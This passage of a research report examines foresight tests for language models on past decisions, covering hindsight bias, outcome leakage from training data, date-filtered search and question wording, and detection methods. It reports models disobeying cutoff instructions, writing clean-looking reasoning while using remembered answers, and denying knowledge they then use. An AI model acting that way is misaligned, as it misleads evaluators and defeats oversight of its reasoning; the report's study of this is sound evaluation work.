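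The evidence on equipment sales is less settled. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the October 2022 wave raised other countries' equipment exports to China by 28%, with the effect visible after about eight months. The August restrictions covered AI chips, so an effect on equipment is easier to attribute to October. However, the method cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of a rise in Chinese demand for the equipment they covered, which China's industrial policy could plausibly have caused. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from a South Korean research institute, reports that China's equipment imports fell by 32.5%, especially in regions with advanced factories and foreign companies. Differences in period and coverage may explain part of the conflict. KIEP also found that Dutch exports rose while Korean ones fell, so a prediction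 that some foreign suppliers would gain is safer to score than one about total imports.

Nvidia's A800 chip is strong evidence of what chip controls do but weak evidence of what the October rule added, because the August restrictions alone had probably given Nvidia enough reason to develop it. Nvidia confirmed on 7 November 2022 that it was offering this modified chip in China, and Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described it as the first reported attempt by a US chipmaker to comply with the new rules. But Nvidia said that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter, which ended on 30 September by the calendar and on 30 October in the company's fiscal year. TechNode (2022) also notes a late-September report that Nvidia was looking for alternatives to offer Chinese customers.

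The later Chinese measures are even harder to attribute. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* records that China restricted exports of graphite, which is used in car batteries, in October 2023. The United States had tightened its chip controls that same month, which is a more obvious trigger than the controls from a year earlier. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. This was the third round of state-led investment in a decade, so China would quite possibly have created another fund anyway. The controls may have made the fund larger, but we can't tell by how much from its timing.

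| Date | Documented event | Source | Attribution to the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Nvidia confirms the A800 for China | Reuters | Weak: the August restrictions were probably enough |
| December 2022 | China files a complaint at the WTO | WTO, dispute DS615 | Strong |
| 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan restrict equipment exports | Bonnet and colleagues | Fairly strong |
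| Visible from about mid-2023 | Other countries sell China more equipment | Bonnet and colleagues; KIEP | Moderate for some suppliers; total disputed |
| Up to August 2024 | US chip exports to China fall | Bonnet and colleagues | Strong for direction; the 21% covers four waves |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the controls | Fortune; CSIS | Strong: it closed loopholes in this rule |
| October 2023 | China restricts graphite exports | CSIS | Weak: the US tightening came in the same month |
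| May 2024 | China announces a $47.5 billion chip fund | CSIS | Weak: third round in a decade |

The October 2023 tightening belongs in the record because it amended the 2022 rule, partly to stop workarounds like the A800. A model that predicted the redesign and then the tightening deserves credit. But the amendment's consequences need a separate case record. Le and colleagues do not clearly separate the effects of later rules when they discuss the 2022 controls. They cite Nvidia's later $5.5 billion write-down on its H20 chip as consistent with harm to chipmakers, although the write-down followed a new licence requirement in April 2025.

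### Late, disputed and unmeasured effects

Whether an effect is positive or negative can depend on when the tester measures it. In the estimates by Bonnet and colleagues, the effect on other countries' chip exports to China was positive at first and turned negative after about eight months. A tester who stopped at six months would have recorded an increase. In the Weibo task, 7 of the 20 outcomes have different labels for the early and late windows. Waiting longer is not always better, because other causes accumulate, as they did when Weibo's second change came during the follow-up period for the first. The tester should fix several windows in advance and have the model assign each prediction to one of them.

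Researchers may also revise an answer long after the record seems complete. Right-to-carry laws oblige US states to issue a permit to carry a concealed handgun to nearly anyone who meets basic conditions. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard concluded in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* that these laws reduced violent crime. In 2004 a National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence and found that it did not establish an effect in either direction. In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber used synthetic control to estimate that violent crime was 13 to 15% higher ten years after adoption than it would have been without the law. A model's prediction that crime would fall would therefore be graded correct against the 1997 study and incorrect against the 2019 one, and could not be graded against the 2004 review.

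The tester can record the date of the answer key and the competing estimates, and score only the predictions on which the credible studies agree. But researchers dispute many effects because they are small, slow or mixed with other causes, so removing disputed cases leaves a test of large and obvious effects. It is better to keep the disputed cases as a separate set, where a model can earn credit for giving a probability near the middle.

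Experts sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. When Huawei released phones with advanced Chinese-made chips, some observers concluded that US export controls had failed. US officials concluded the opposite, CEPA reports, because they considered the chips costly and years behind American ones. A case record can include the release of the phones, but not a verdict that the controls "failed".

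Other effects go unmeasured, and a decision can itself make measurement harder. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growing secrecy to earlier US sanctions, which had often followed Chinese announcements. Its database covers only 10 to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance, so it provides weak evidence for scoring a prediction that US export controls would slow the growth of that performance. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) notes that there was also still little empirical evidence on how export controls affect the financial performance of the foreign firms they target. The record should mark such effects as unknown.

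### Annotators who know the ending

The people who compile a case record know the outcome, which affects their judgement of why it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. He told some participants that one of the four had happened and told others nothing, then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. Participants who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account participants considered relevant.

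Both effects can distort a case record. An annotator who knows that China restricted graphite may see retaliation as the natural consequence of the chip controls and rate the causal link too highly. They may also fill the account of what was known with facts about China's control of minerals, which gives the model a hint that nobody had in October 2022. Telling annotators to ignore the outcome is unlikely to solve this. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the result, and their estimates still leaned towards it.

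Dividing the work among several people should help more. One person can compile the background using only documents from before the decision date, ideally for a decision whose aftermath they don't know. Before anyone looks up what followed, someone else can write down what evidence each grade of attribution requires. The tester can also measure the remaining bias with a version of Fischhoff's design, by giving annotators a list of later events, some of them invented. If annotators attribute the invented events to the decision about as confidently as the real ones, their grades reflect how well an event fits the story, and the tester should not use those grades to score a model.

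## Outcome knowledge stored in the model

The participants in Fischhoff's experiment could not set aside an outcome they knew, and a language model can have a similar problem. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training text well. If some of that text describes how a decision turned out, the parameters may retain the outcome even if the tester leaves it out of the case record.

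### How outcomes reach the parameters

A model can learn an outcome from training text that does not contain the tester's question. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the events that settle an outcome also shape what people write afterwards, so any text written between the decision date and the knowledge cutoff can reveal it. This includes news reports, retrospectives, market commentary and passing remarks. For the chip controls of October 2022, an article about car batteries that mentions China's graphite restrictions would be enough.

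On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, whether the shares had gone up or down on 29 July, giving it only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If a tester had shown it the announcement and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would have revealed little about its judgement.

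*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) had demonstrated the problem earlier with an older model, Llama 2 70B. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors. They asked it to predict each firm's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. "COVID-19", a term that did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% without that restriction. Some of the leakage was subtler. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, but in only 2.2% when the model predicted 2019 risks from 2018 calls.

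Sarkar and Vafa also had the model pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time even when the winning margin was between 0.5% and 2%, although nobody can reliably predict races that close. This is convincing evidence of leakage only if the biographies contained no hint of the result, which is a concern with web pages that people edit after an election. The COVID-19 finding does not have this weakness. Either test can provide evidence of leakage, but a model's failure to predict the outcomes would not rule it out.

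### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

One precaution is to use only outcomes from after the model's knowledge cutoff. However, a developer's stated cutoff applies to the training data as a whole, and a model's knowledge may end at different dates for different sources. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes these differences partly to web archives, whose recent snapshots contain a lot of old text, and partly to imperfect removal of duplicates.

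*LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's date with the date that the model itself gives and with the points at which its measured knowledge drops:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

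The dates that the models themselves give are much too early, so a tester who relied on them would admit many cases whose outcomes the model knows. Most of the models also show more than one drop in accuracy, because their knowledge tends to become sparser before it ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by fitting a high plateau, a decline and a low plateau to a model's monthly accuracy on financial questions, with 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. This gives dates for the start and end of the decline. A cautious tester would use only outcomes from after the decline ends.

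A model's knowledge of outcomes tends to end before its developer's official cutoff, which makes that date a cautious one to test from. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured when knowledge of market outcomes ended in twelve models, seven of which had an official cutoff. It ended three to eight months before the official date in five of the seven, in the same month in one, and a month later in one. Even so, *OracleProto* (2026) treats a disclosed cutoff as a practical basis for testing and not as a guarantee that later information is absent.

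The measured cutoff date also depends on the question. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on financial facts dated after mid-2021, although Meta gives December 2023 as the model's cutoff. Gao and colleagues found that the same model still gave definite answers about whether share prices had risen or fallen on dates throughout 2023. The two results are compatible because people repeat the direction of a large price move more often than the exact figure, and because a model can give a definite answer without being right. In Qian and colleagues' test, the model's responses still indicated that it knew the facts for dates up to early 2023.

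Whether an effect can be used in a foresight test depends on when it became public, not on when the decision was made. The training data of a model with a January 2025 cutoff may cover China's 2023 graphite restrictions, but not the April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip. The tester can therefore keep a case and exclude only the effects that became public before the cutoff, although those effects may still help the model predict the later ones.

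### Why well-known cases leak most

Zhang and Stadie use a simple model to work out how much a leak improves a score. Let H be the probability the model would have given without the leak, and Y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The leak pulls the answer towards the outcome by a fraction w:

P = (1 − w)H + wY.

The squared error without the leak is b = (H − Y)². The leak reduces it by

b × w(2 − w).

Suppose an effect occurred, and the model would have given it a 30% chance without any knowledge of the outcome. The squared error of that forecast would be 0.49. If w is one half, the forecast rises to 65% and the error falls by three quarters, to about 0.12. If the forecast without outcome knowledge had been 90%, the error would have been only 0.01, so even perfect recall could not have reduced it by more than 0.01.

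Leakage therefore raises scores most for effects that were surprising at the time and widely written about afterwards. A collection of famous failures consists mostly of such effects, so leakage inflates scores on it more than scores on a random sample of decisions.

Gao and colleagues' data show the influence of news coverage. They repeated the Kodak question for tens of thousands of other headlines, and the average probability that the model gave to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic dominated the financial news. For companies' capital spending, which gets much less attention, the average peaked at only 0.05, also in 2020, and had a second peak during the 2008 financial crisis.

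Zhang and Stadie's formula assumes that remembered information makes the model's answer more accurate. Remembered information may not do this if the usual story is wrong, as it probably is for the Delhi cobra bounty.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Nearly all historical decisions took place before any current model's training cutoff. Some testers use them anyway by instructing the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date, a method called simulated ignorance. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model had seen their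 answers.

The researchers asked each question with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the outcomes. They ran each combination three times, averaged the probabilities and computed the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked, a model would do about equally well on the earlier and later questions.

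The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets, but all nine models still did significantly better on the questions whose answers they were supposed to ignore. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving a difference of 0.010 in the Brier score, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues hypothesize that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. That fits the evidence on coverage above.

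Step-by-step reasoning made little difference once the instruction was in place, but it gave the researchers a written trace to inspect. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check these traces for references to anything after the simulated date. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36 traces. Three of the nine models were reasoning-optimised, meaning that they had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o found no such references in 98.8% of their traces, against 98.2% for the other six models. Yet the reasoning-optimised models had a larger remaining gap, at 0.097 against 0.067 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.086 against 0.064 without it.

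The difference between 98.8% and 98.2% is trivial. The more important result is that nearly all the traces looked clean while the gap persisted, so a tester can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning. Li and colleagues think reinforcement learning teaches models to write compliant reasoning that still arrives at the remembered answer. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and with only three reasoning-optimised models, the larger gap could have another cause.

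Individual answers are harder to interpret. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which plainly violated the knowledge cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. Li and colleagues call this a likely case of hidden recall, but a well-informed person could have given the same answer in January 2023.

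Li and colleagues tested whether the main result could be explained by the later questions being harder. They used questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, around the end of that year. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these questions, with a Brier score of 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did better, with 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was not just the better forecaster. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff. The two sets of questions were about equally hard for human forecasters, who scored 0.232 and 0.243 when judged on their predictions from the first two weeks of each question.

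This reply is largely convincing. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have known more about the background to the late-2024 questions, as well as the answers. But the instruction told both models to use nothing from after January 2023, so it failed in either case. *TEMPO* (2026) reports a similar failure when two models ranked stocks. Even with an instruction about the date, the measured leakage rates were 5.4% and 12.7%, and the models quoted later closing prices outright.

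### Comparing scores on either side of the cutoff

Li and colleagues had human forecasts and several models with different cutoffs to help them interpret the gap. Testers usually rely on a cruder check, comparing one model's scores before and after its cutoff and treating a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No outcome could have been in the training data, yet four of the five models did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's background knowledge goes out of date as events move further past its cutoff, and this alone can cause a drop in scores that looks like leakage.

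A score that stays level across the training cutoff does not prove that the test is free of leaked outcomes. For outcomes before the cutoff, the tester can measure the model's actual error but not the error it would have made without any leak. If the average squared error on these cases is 0.10, the error without a leak could be anything from 0.10 to 1, so a leak could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.90. Adding more past cases does not narrow this range.

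To separate a model's forecasting skill from its memory of outcomes, the tester needs an outside reference, such as the training cutoff or a second model. Forecasting skill should change gradually with the date of the case, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there measures leakage. The second model should have had no access to the outcomes, but its knowledge should go out of date in the same way. The tester can then use difference-in-differences to compare the two models' changes in error.

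Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff among leading models. Five other models that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison showed no significant leakage at the boundaries tested. That result is less reassuring for historical cases, because people have had four decades to write about New Coke but little time to write about an event from the month before a cutoff.

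### Probing for recall

Gao and colleagues' method looks for memory of each outcome separately. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B with 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023:

1. They asked whether the company's shares went up or down on the day after the headline. They gave only the company and the date, and allowed three answers: "up", "down" and "unknown".
2. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer as its first token (a word or part of a word). The recall score R is the probability of "up" plus that of "down".
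3. They checked whether the recalled direction matched what had happened. It predicted returns in the half of the sample with higher recall scores, but not in the other half.
4. They showed the model the headline and asked for an ordinary forecast F, scored +1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad.
5. They tested whether the forecasts worked better where recall was stronger.

The last step uses a regression of the next day's return on F, R and their product:

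return = β₁F + β₂R + β₃(F × R) + controls + error.

If memory does not contribute to the forecasts, β₃ should be about zero. Gao and colleagues estimated it at 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64, well beyond what chance would usually produce. A one-step improvement in the forecast went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was zero and 0.30 higher when it was one. They found the same pattern, but weaker, when the model predicted capital spending from earnings calls.

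Recall fell to almost zero after the December 2023 cutoff, with all 7,806 queries about 2024 scoring below 0.0001. The headline forecasts still predicted returns, so the model had some real forecasting ability, but β₃ was no longer significant.

The collapse is strong evidence that the recall score measures exposure in training. The loss of significance in β₃ is weaker evidence, because the recall scores for 2024 varied too little for a useful comparison. The earlier result could therefore still have another explanation. Headlines may matter more on days with heavy coverage, which would improve forecasts for those days even without memory.

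The method needs some adjustment for policy decisions, because their effects are easier to guess than share price movements. Whether a share price rises or falls on a given day is close to a coin toss, so a confident answer based only on a name and a date suggests memory. But a model that has never read about the aftermath of the 2022 chip controls could still infer from their name that China might retaliate. The tester should ask about details that nobody could infer, such as the size of China's 2024 chip fund, and include some invented decisions to measure how often the model answers confidently when it has nothing to remember.

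### Changing only the date

A model that doesn't recall a particular outcome may still know that the period went badly. For example, it could predict that a bank merger dated 2007 will fail because it knows about the 2008 financial crisis, even if it remembers nothing about the merger. Jia's tests measure this kind of hindsight using only the model's answers.

The model receives a summary of the US economy for one of 258 months between January 2005 and June 2026, containing only figures published by then. It writes eight market hypotheses, each with a predicted direction. Jia presents the same data in four ways: with the date and other dated context, with the date alone, with neither, and with a false date 66 months away. He then subtracts the share of pessimistic predictions in 36 calm months from the share in 11 crisis months. Some difference would be reasonable because crisis data look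 worse, but if adding the date widens it, the model must be using what it knows about the period.

The date had a significant effect in all six of the 2026 models Jia tested and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which he could measure it. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it widened the difference by 38 percentage points. With false dates, the pessimism tended to follow the label, so models made gloomier predictions from an ordinary month's data when it was labeled with a date from a crisis.

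Jia also adapted the recall probe for models that do not expose token probabilities. He asked each question up to 20 times, counted how often the model committed to an answer, and checked whether those answers were right. Three small models often committed to an answer but were right only about half the time, which means they were guessing. Llama 3.1 70B did recall outcomes, but only up to its official cutoff, and adding the date had no significant effect on its hypotheses. A model can therefore store an outcome without using it in a particular task.

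These tests cost only about $19–30 for a mid-priced commercial model, but their results are fragile. When Jia ran the same Qwen model at a different numerical precision, the effect of the date fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant. The 11 crisis months come from only three crises, and the results concern a single task, apart from a smaller check on government bonds.

### Asking the model what it knows

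A simpler method would be to ask the model whether it already knows each outcome and drop the cases where it does. Qian and colleagues tested this with 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. They first asked the model to choose the correct value from three or four options. In a separate question, they asked it to choose a value and state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. Finally, they asked it to predict the value, with and without an instruction to answer as of the end of the previous month.

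The researchers used 1,340 of the facts to measure knowledge. They left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would not score well. Chance accuracy was about 27%.

| | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims not to know | Claims to know: no date → past date | Accuracy: no date → past date |
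|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5 responded that it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess. When told to answer as of 31 December 2020, it gave the same figure as a prediction. Across the whole set, the instruction to answer as of a past date almost eliminated the model's claims to know the outcome but left its accuracy virtually unchanged, so a tester who read only the claims would have wrongly concluded that the instruction had worked.

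Removing the facts that GPT-5 claimed to know did not help much either. On the remaining facts from before its measured knowledge boundary, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% on facts from after the boundary.

The denials may not be deceptive. A model may be unable to produce a figure but still recognise it among four options, and it may sometimes get the answer by extending a trend. Self-reports are still not a safe filter, because recognition is enough to raise the score. Foresight tests with fixed answers, such as "increase", "stable" and "decrease", have the same problem.

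### Checks that need no access to the weights

A model's weights are its stored parameters, and most commercial developers keep them private. A tester of past decisions can still run several checks through ordinary questions:

- Measure where the model's knowledge ends, using dated facts of the same kind as the effects in the case records. For a test on regulation, these could be the outcomes of minor rules, month by month.
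- Ask about each effect repeatedly, giving only the decision's name and date and allowing "unknown" as an answer. Mix in invented decisions and effects that did not occur, to measure guessing.
- Search the predictions for anachronisms. An answer dated 7 October 2022 that mentions Nvidia's A800 almost certainly draws on later knowledge, because Nvidia only confirmed the chip that November.
- Compare scores on recalled and unrecalled effects of similar difficulty. If the model does well only on the recalled ones, the overall score is poor evidence of foresight.
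- Give the same cases to a model whose training ended before the outcomes, if a capable enough one exists.

Effects that the model recalls should not count towards its foresight score, though the tester can report them separately. Effects that it does not recall when asked the short question are safer to score, but the full case record contains many more cues than a name and a date, and may prompt the model to recall an outcome that the short question did not. Knowledge of the period can also improve a prediction, even when the model recalls nothing about the decision.

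A low leakage rate may also mean only that the model has no stored knowledge of the outcomes. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points out that complying with a cutoff is trivial for a model with no knowledge of later events. In that case, the low rate is no evidence that the tester's instruction works, and a newer model could fail on the same cases. The tester therefore has to repeat the checks for every model and configuration. The checks cover only stored knowledge, not outcomes that can reach the model through search results or the wording of the question.

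## Outcome knowledge in search results and question wording

Information about an outcome can still reach a model that finished training before the outcome occurred. If the model can search the web, it may find pages that report what happened. Even without search, the case description and questions may reveal the outcome, because people who know it have usually written both.

### Searching today's web for old pages

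Testers let models search because it can greatly improve their forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater on prediction markets that were still open. On the 64 questions that closed soon afterwards, the system's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without.

For past decisions, the usual shortcut is to search today's web with a date filter, which limits results to pages from before a given day. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, had a language model write 10 to 20 queries for each, set Google's filter to the day the question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo's filter gave usable results for 389 of the questions.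 A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The later text got into the search results in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 filter, although its publisher had kept adding launches until 2023. A list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. One page said it was last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, so a reader could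 infer that there had been none by 2024.

The question-level percentages are less certain than the examples. A question counts as leaked if the rating model marks any of its hundred or so pages as giving the answer, so wrongly marking one page in 200 would by itself make about 40% of questions count as leaked. Two people checked 134 pages and the model matched their ratings on 76% of them, but this sample is too small to rule out such an error rate.

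To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff, each with at least one page that gave the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages rated as major or direct leaks. The drop to 0.108 probably overstates the effect of leaks in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions with direct leaks and removed the clean pages, about 74 per question. The rating model also knew the correct answers, so it may have marked some old pages as leaks because they supported those answers.

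Models may also differ in how much they benefit from leaks. When Alur and colleagues compared models inside their system, gpt-oss-120b seemed best, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.120 for the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4. They then found that 17% of gpt-oss-120b's news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Leakage can therefore change which model ranks first, as well as improving every model's score.

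Search results for older decisions probably contain later information more often, because publishers have had longer to update the pages. In the audit, more than 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025.

Even if every page containing later text is removed, the search engine's ranking can still reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Similarly, a model researching the 2022 chip controls might find old articles about Chinese graphite near the top of its results, and their ranking would hint at the later restrictions on graphite.

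### Frozen archives

A safer method is to search a fixed set of documents saved before the cutoff. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to forecasting. It provides tens of thousands of stored web pages for each of several hundred resolved questions, and the model researches each question using only those pages. Wildman and colleagues report that the results were comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, now runs a third edition with 2,386 questions.

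Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out two limitations of this approach in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. The benchmark's search tool has used a live Google search to rank results before dropping pages that are not in the store, so later events can still affect the order. In the second edition, the developers collected the pages while each question was still open. A tester who picks a decision from 2022 today can't do that and has to rely on whatever archives other people kept at the time.

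*HINDCAST* makes use of such an archive. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, took monthly copies of the discussion site Reddit from January 2024 to January 2026, which contain about 18.3 million posts and comments after filtering. The test works as follows:

1. The tester picks a question from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and sets a cutoff date before the market closes.
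2. The model searches the archive, and the database returns only documents created before the cutoff.
3. The model gives a probability, which the tester scores against the outcome.
4. The tester also compares it with the market price at the cutoff, which is a human forecast based on the public information of the time.

The market price gives the tester a reference for how predictable the event was. A model that beats an active market by a wide margin may well have seen the outcome. Most policy and business decisions never had a market, so a foresight test would need another reference for them, such as expert forecasts published before the decision date.

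Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models that Ye and colleagues tested. The best result was for Qwen3-32B, whose score went from 0.234 to 0.179. However, Wang and colleagues note that Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which the posts strongly supported the side that later won. The gain would probably be smaller on questions chosen without looking at the outcome. Even on the selected questions, searching made the models worse on entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no", but the models took fans' enthusiasm as evidence for "yes".

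Frozen archives also restrict what a model can research, which is the main objection to them in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). The paper instead proposes passing live search results through a filter that is given both the question and the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, this filter once withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. Such a filter can remove documents that were right at the time and leave those that were wrong, which would make good forecasting look harder than it was.

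Wang and colleagues' own benchmark combines an archive with live search. The archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026, plus the last version of 684 Wikipedia articles from before that date. A language model filters the live results and is not given the question or the answer. It judges only whether all the text on a page was public by the cutoff date, and withholds the whole page if it was not or if the timing is unclear. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

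The researchers tested eight models with the archive, with live search, with both, and with neither. GPT-6 Astra's results, converted to Brier scores, were 0.209 with neither, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both. The archive can't contain later text, so most of the improvement must come from legitimate research. The small extra gain from live search could be due to better sources or to some remaining leakage. The difference between the archive alone and the combination was not statistically significant for any model.

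### Checking the evidence a model used

A tester can examine the evidence after running a test with live search. Alur and colleagues gave a language model the search results and the passages that the forecasting system cited, and had it flag any that implied knowledge from after the cutoff.

The researchers checked the judge by hand on 502 search records. It had missed 9 of the 25 leaks, although they describe it as a detector that rarely misses one, and had wrongly flagged 65 clean records. Across all 4,411 search responses, the judge had flagged 236. Applying the results of the hand check to the full set, the researchers estimated that about 1.65% of responses contained a leak.

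That estimate is probably too low. The judge flagged 16% of the records in the hand-checked sample but 5% of the full set, so the sample seems to contain too many flagged records. This overstates the share of leaks the judge catches. Among the records it passed as clean, 9 of 421 contained a leak. At that rate, it would have missed about 89 leaks in the full set, not the 26 that Alur and colleagues calculated, and the overall share of records with leaks would be about 3%.

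They then estimated how much the leaks could have helped, using two deliberately pessimistic calculations:

- Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, although about 80% of the removed responses were clean.
- Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, as if the system had no skill there, gave 0.1166.

Both changes are tiny, which is good evidence that the flagged leaks made little difference, but neither calculation accounts for the leaks that the judge missed. The result on open markets is more reassuring because no leak was possible there, and the system still scored about as well as the market (0.100 against 0.111). However, 64 questions are too few to show which was more accurate.

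The low leakage rate also can't be assumed to hold for other models, since gpt-oss-120b had far more leaks in the same system. It doesn't contradict the audit of date filters, which counted any later information on a page, even if it was irrelevant to the question. Alur and colleagues had also blocked several sites that often leaked, such as pages with live share prices.

### Summaries and questions written afterwards

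Even when the model can't search the web, the hindsight that Fischhoff measured can affect which facts the tester includes in a summary. For example, people in Hanoi knew in 1902 that the city paid for rat tails, so this belongs in the case record. A short modern summary is almost certain to include it because the rat farmers exploited it, but in the documents of the time it would have been one administrative detail among many. A model that reads it in a three-sentence summary has been pointed to the loophole, even though every word of the summary was true before the outcome. The summary will also tend to leave out worries that never came true, which may have seemed just as serious at the time.

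Questions can give away even more, because people rarely ask about an obscure effect unless it happened. Suppose an effect had a 5% chance of occurring, and a tester is 20 times as likely to ask about it if it did occur. The odds that it occurred, given that the tester asked, are

(0.05 / 0.95) × 20 ≈ 1.05,

or a probability of about 51%. A model that knows how the tester wrote the questions could raise its forecast from 5% to 51% without knowing anything about the decision.

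Paleka and colleagues found this problem in questions that language models had generated from news articles. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the wording reveals that the answer is "yes". They estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. Wang and colleagues report that over 40% of the selected questions in OpenForesight, another collection generated from news, contained the answer itself before its developers edited them.

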